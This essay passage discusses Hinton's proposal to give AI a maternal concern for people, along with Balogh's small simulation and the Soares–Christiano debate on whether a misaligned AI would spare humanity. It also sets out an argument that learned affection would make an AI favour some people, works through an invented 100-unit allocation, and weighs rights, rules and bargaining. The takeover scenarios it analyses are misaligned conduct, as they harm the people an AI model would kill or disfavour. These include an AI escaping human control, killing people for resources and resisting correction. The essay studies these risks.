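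He has repeated the idea since, and in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he explained how the control would work. A baby can control what its mother does by crying, because her instinct pushes her to respond. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he added that a mother may want to sleep through the crying but wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton wants developers to design an AI that could rewrite its own code but, for a similar reason, wouldn't want to remove its concern for people.

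Critics have attacked the comparison with mothers. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that mothers don't all feel an immediate bond with their babies and often learn to love them over time. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy describes a California law, in force since 2001, that lets mothers leave newborn babies at a hospital without penalty, which would be unnecessary if maternal care were automatic. These are good objections to the word "instinct", but they weaken the proposal less, because an AI would have to learn its affection anyway.

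Favouritism is a bigger problem. Mothers play more affectionately with more attractive infants, so even maternal care depends partly on looks. Gopnik (2023) writes in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* that care typically arises in close personal relationships. But a widely used AI would have to care for billions of people, most of whom it had never dealt with.

Nobody has shown how to build such AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) describes the proposal as theoretical. When asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes that answer and makes an early attempt in a very small simulated world.

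In Balogh's simulation, people become thirsty and ask a neural network for water. The network can serve them or earn a reward by doing its own task, but it must answer each request within two steps. A second network, the "mother", first teaches it which actions are acceptable, and is then removed. From then on, the network may choose only among acceptable actions, however large the reward for its own task. It judges an action by which of 27 roles the situation fits, based on facts such as whether somebody needs help and how much time is left, but not on people's names. If an action affects several people, the network judges it by the outcome for the worst-off person.

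This design prevents favouritism as long as the description of the situation is accurate. But Balogh provides that description in advance and leaves the problem of recognising the same need in differently worded requests to later work. A real system could start to favour some people at that step, for example if it interpreted articulate requests more accurately than confused ones.

The 27 roles also stopped working when help was scarce. If two people ask for water at once with two steps left, the old judgements still allow the network to spend the first step on its own task, which leaves time to serve only one of them. A limited water supply caused similar mistakes. Balogh shows that adding between 4 and 10 roles would restore the missing distinctions. Under the paper's scoring, judging by the worst-off person has another weakness. When two people are waiting and only one step remains, at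 least one will go without help no matter what the network does, so helping one scores no better than helping neither.

### Would an AI be slightly kind?

Hinton wants an AI to care about people more than about itself. Two AI safety researchers, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, had earlier discussed whether a trace of kindness might be enough.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a powerful AI with no concern for people would kill them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun for something else, and because people might build a rival to it. He compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI that felt the same way about people wouldn't kill them, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to make one.

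Christiano replied that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival could therefore determine whether an AI spares people. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but saw no good reason to put the chance at 99 per cent.

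Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he thought it might then keep an "optimised" imitation of humanity, which he would count as killing us. Here the two disagree more about what an AI would care about than about whether it would care at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at greater length in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI could easily care about people in the wrong way. It could grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It could impose the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

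The supplement calls these examples, not predictions. They show that an AI could care about people in many bad ways, but not how likely each one is. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of writing about ordinary decency, in which helping people usually includes asking them what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would pick up its preferences from its training text like this, or keep them once it could modify itself, and no existing AI is intelligent enough to show whether they are right.

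### The argument from charismatic species

Most of this debate treats humanity as a single group that an AI either spares or doesn't. The evidence about animals suggests a further problem, which can be set out as an argument:

1. Learned affection responds to cues, such as a face, a familiar name or a cry.
2. These cues follow need or moral standing only imperfectly.
3. Protection is limited, so giving more to one person can leave less for another.
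4. Therefore, an AI guided by learned affection will protect some people more than others for reasons unrelated to their need or moral standing.

This argument is an inference from the conservation evidence, and no published author appears to make it in full. Soares's example of horses comes close, but he uses it to discuss whether humanity would survive. Some people in online discussions have pointed out that human kindness often doesn't extend beyond a person's own group, and that an AI that learned from people might inherit the same limits.

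The first premise is well supported for people, who respond differently to the same baby or wild animal when researchers alter its picture. It is less certain for AI. Language models also change their answers when researchers edit a face or reword a label, but these answers may be unrelated to affection.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise in international grants, disaster news and small loans. But the mismatch isn't inevitable. Hinton's own example, a baby's cry, is a fairly good sign that the baby needs something, although some babies are too ill to cry. Developers could try to train an AI to respond to better signs of need.

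The third premise is true of any system that has to allocate a fixed budget or a single dose of medicine, but it is much less clear whether it would be true of a superintelligence.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing overrides the affection. A nurse can be fonder of one patient than another and still give both the right dose. The argument also doesn't establish how large the inequality would be. If affection only decided between equally needy people, it might do little harm.

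### What could play the part of charisma?

People have no direct equivalent of a tiger's stripes, but several things might make an AI favour some of them.

| Possible cue | How it might work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text about a group | The system knows more about the group's lives and problems | Conjectural, with some evidence against it |
| Language | The system understands requests better in languages it has seen more often | Conjectural as a cause of favouritism |
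| Frequency of contact | Regular users provide more of the feedback used in training | Conjectural |
| Manner | Polite or articulate people resemble those it has learned to help | Conjectural, though the wording of labels has been tested |
| Youth | Infant-like faces or voices prompt more care | Conjectural for infant-like features |
| Likeness to the people who trained it | Raters approve of sympathy for people like themselves | Conjectural |

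GPT-4o's preference for Japanese over American lives is evidence against the first cue, the amount of text about a group, since English-language writing surely contains more about Americans. More text may include more criticism, so volume alone seems a poor guide to which lives a model favors.

Researchers have tested two cues that aren't in the table, an attractive face and a connection with the model itself. Both affected models' answers, but the models had no real protection to distribute in either test.

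How often people use an AI deserves more study, because it could create a loop like the one that makes well-promoted birds popular. If a company trains its system on feedback from regular users, the system will suit them better, so they will use it more and provide more feedback. People who rarely use it would have little influence on what it learned to care about. Researchers could test for favouritism by having a regular user and a stranger describe the same emergency to a system, then comparing how much of a limited supply it gives each of them.

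### Dividing 100 units of protection

Suppose an AI system has 100 units of protection to divide among its daily users, its occasional users and people who never use it. The daily users need 20 units, the occasional users 30 and the non-users 50, so there is just enough for everyone. But the system has grown fond of the people it knows, and its affection for the three groups is in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

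| Group (invented numbers) | By need | By appeal | 20 units each, then by appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 20 | 60 | 44 |
| Occasional users | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Non-users | 50 | 10 | 24 |
| Unmet need | 0 | 40 | 26 |

Dividing by appeal gives daily users three times what they need and non-users a fifth. Occasional users get exactly what they need, but only by coincidence, so looking at that group alone would not reveal a problem.

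In the last column, each of the three groups is guaranteed 20 units, and the system divides the remaining 40 by appeal. The non-users' share more than doubles but is still less than half of what they need. Raising the flat minimum can't meet their need, because even an equal split would give them only about 33 units.

A minimum based on need works better. Guaranteeing every group half of what it needs takes only 50 units, and dividing the rest by appeal leaves the groups with 40, 30 and 30. The non-users end up with more than under the flat minimum, even though the guarantee is smaller. But the system would need information about each group's needs, and it has the least about the people who never use it.

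A larger supply would also help. If 500 units were divided purely by appeal, the non-users would get the 50 they need. Daily users would get 300, so the shares would be as unequal as before, but nobody would go without. With the flat minimum of 20, 360 units would be enough.

### Where the analogy is weak

Abundance could remove most of the problem with favouritism if Christiano is right that keeping people alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. The AI might have favourites and still give everyone enough. On Kiva, for example, less attractive borrowers waited only a few hours longer for their loans.

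But Christiano expects deaths mainly because resources or time might be short. Rival AI systems at war might need to take resources from people, and a relatively weak AI might kill many people while taking over. Another participant in the discussion estimated, with "extremely rough" odds, that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and that two-thirds of those cases would leave nobody alive. That implies about a one-in-six chance that a small group would survive, although the same person later considered mass death notably less likely. If an AI spared only a few people, what made it like them would matter a great deal.

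Two people differ much less than a tiger and a snail do, so an AI's preferences among people might be weaker than people's preferences among animals. But donors and governments still treated people unequally in the loans and disaster relief described earlier.

An AI might also feel affection for humanity as a whole and have no favourites. This would protect the species, but not necessarily each person. Conservationists can consider a species fairly secure when it has a few thousand members, as with the numbat, and some are willing to kill individual animals for the good of a population. An AI that thought about humanity this way could be satisfied with far fewer people than are alive now.

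An AI that was fond of us might also want to improve us. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that even people who love nature might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from it, and suggests that an AI might preserve a version of humanity edited to its taste. Dogs are a more familiar example, since people who were fond of them bred the Pekinese. Another part of the supplement, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, considers an AI that valued people as historical relics and concludes that this would be horrible too.

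**People can state their needs**, unlike the animals that conservationists protect. An AI could ask everyone what they needed, which would be a large advantage over conservation. Asking would least help people who have no access to the system, speak a language it handles badly, or are too young or ill to answer. And if the AI relied too heavily on requests, persuasive people could get more than their share.

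The most practical objection is that developers can train an AI to follow **explicit principles**, such as "help the person in greatest danger first". An AI that reliably followed such a rule could have favourites without acting on them. But in the simulated harvest, small changes to the instructions altered how often models spared animals, which suggests that such rules can be fragile. Hinton worries about an AI that people can no longer correct, and such an AI would need a reason to keep following the rule.

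### Affection, rights, rules and bargaining

Affection can protect people even if they have no power, but it leaves the decision with the protector. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people shouldn't want to become the pets of superintelligent computers, even friendly ones. A pet with a kind owner may live well, but it has no say in whether the kindness continues.

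Hinton treats this dependence as part of the plan. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", according to TechCentral.ie (2026). But people would also be unable to remove an AI mother that favoured others over them.

**Rights** would give people a claim to protection whether or not the AI liked them. But someone has to enforce rights, and the recognition of crabs in British law has so far changed little about how people may treat them. A court might be able to restrain the company that runs an AI system, but it would be much less likely to restrain a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Hinton made a similar point in Tenerife when he said that people don't think chickens deserve rights because they consider themselves cleverer than chickens. He questioned whether intelligence should decide who has rights, since humans may soon not be the most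 intelligent beings.

Rules based on need are easier to check than affection, because people can read a rule and test it on difficult cases before a system uses it. Such rules can still fail in cases nobody anticipated, like the second thirsty person in Balogh's simulation. If people can still correct the system, they can at least see the failure and rewrite the rule. It would be much harder to find out why a system was slightly fonder of one town than another.

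Bargaining doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes paying AI systems for their work and building institutions that let people and AI systems make credible contracts. He would also train the systems to be very risk-averse, which should make them prefer a reliable payment to a gamble on taking over.

Soares doubts that people could keep a strong bargaining position. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Before then, bargaining would favour those who own something the AI wants, such as computer chips or power stations. People with nothing to offer would have to rely on somebody to bargain for them, on rules, or on affection, much as a baby does.
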